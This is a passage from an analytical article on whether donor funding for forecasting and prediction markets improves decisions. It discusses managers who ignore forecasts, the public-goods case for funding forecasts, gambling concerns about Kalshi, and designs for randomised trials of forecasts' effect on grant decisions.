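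He blames politics inside the organisations. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and ignored accurate warnings about late products, budget overruns and unhappy customers. Acting on a warning would have required somebody to admit a mistake or give up some control. He also defends the cost of trying to influence governments. A forecasting group may need former senior officials just to get a meeting, and a contract can then take months or be impossible to get, so an $8 million grant buys less than it seems to.

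He sells forecasting systems, so he has a reason to blame his customers instead of his product, and he gives no figures on how accurate the ignored forecasts were. But if his account is right, it is a problem for the Swift Centre as well as for the funders of platforms, because his companies worked inside institutions for paying clients and managers still ignored the forecasts. Paying more people for this work would help only if they also changed what managers gain or lose by listening. The Swift Centre's projects with officials and AI companies may be doing this, but donors would need evidence that the clients changed their decisions.

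Charities that support forecasting face the same test. The Swift Centre's director says many organisations in effective altruism enjoy reading forecasts but don't use them to make their own decisions. One exception is Coefficient Giving, which says its grant-makers often predict the outcomes of grants to test and refine their judgement. Its published records could be a good place to look for an effect of forecasting, because it both makes the forecasts and spends the money.

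### Markets that pay for themselves

Much of the argument was about prediction markets, although the largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, have each raised billions of dollars from investors and no longer need donations. Abramovitch estimates that people trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, much of it on sport and short-term changes in the price of bitcoin. He takes this as evidence that markets can become very popular without improving important decisions.

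Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, explains why this might happen. A prediction market settles its questions clearly but has no built-in connection to a decision, so it risks becoming a casino. A stock market has that connection because people who buy a company's new shares give it money to carry out its plans. Sempere's view carries some weight because he has worked in forecasting for years and lost funding when the programme ended.

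Several people replied that donors should stop supporting whatever customers or investors will pay for, and keep funding public goods. A public good is something that many people can use without paying, so a market may not supply it even if it is worth having. Suppose a forecast of AI's effects on jobs costs $20,000 and would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 organisations. None of them would buy it alone, even though it would be worth $50,000 to them in total. Vivalt also sees a case for donors to fund forecasts for institutions that would use them but have no authority to spend money on them, and basic research whose results help everyone.

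This answers Abramovitch's argument that useful forecasts would attract buyers, but only for forecasts that people use. If just ten of the 50 organisations would act on the jobs forecast, it is worth $10,000 and the donor loses money. A forecast may have no buyers because it is a public good or because it is useless. A donor can tell which by asking the organisations in advance what they would do with the forecast.

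Some commenters worried about the markets' growth itself. They argued that Kalshi has become a way around state restrictions on sports betting, and that gambling addiction can ruin people's lives. If early donations helped make such markets popular, donors should count that harm too. No one in the discussion gave a good estimate of how much the donations contributed.

### Testing the effect on decisions

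The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some decision-makers receive forecasts and others don't. Vivalt told Abramovitch that she knew of no such trial but was working on one. In her own research, forecasts help her decide how many participants an experiment needs.

She hasn't published the design, but a simple version shows what a trial could detect. Suppose a foundation records its preliminary decision on each grant application, then gives its staff a forecast for a random half of the applications and a memo without a forecast for the rest. If staff change 10% of their decisions without a forecast and 20% with one, the foundation needs about 200 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If forecasts raise the rate only from 10% to 12%, it needs nearly 4,000 in each group.

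A large foundation could run the first version in a year or two. Few foundations could run the second, so a trial that showed no effect wouldn't rule out a small one, which might be enough to justify the cost when budgets are large. The foundation would also have to follow the grants for several years to learn whether the changed decisions were better. No trial of this kind can test the decisions that AI forecasters most want to influence, such as whether to restrict a dangerous model, because governments make too few of them.

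For those decisions, the founder of Inkling Markets suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect their actions. An official could write down what she would do if the forecast were 10%, 30% or 60%. If she would do the same thing in every case, nobody needs to pay for the forecast. Otherwise, the forecast could affect her decision, and a reviewer can later check whether she followed her plan.
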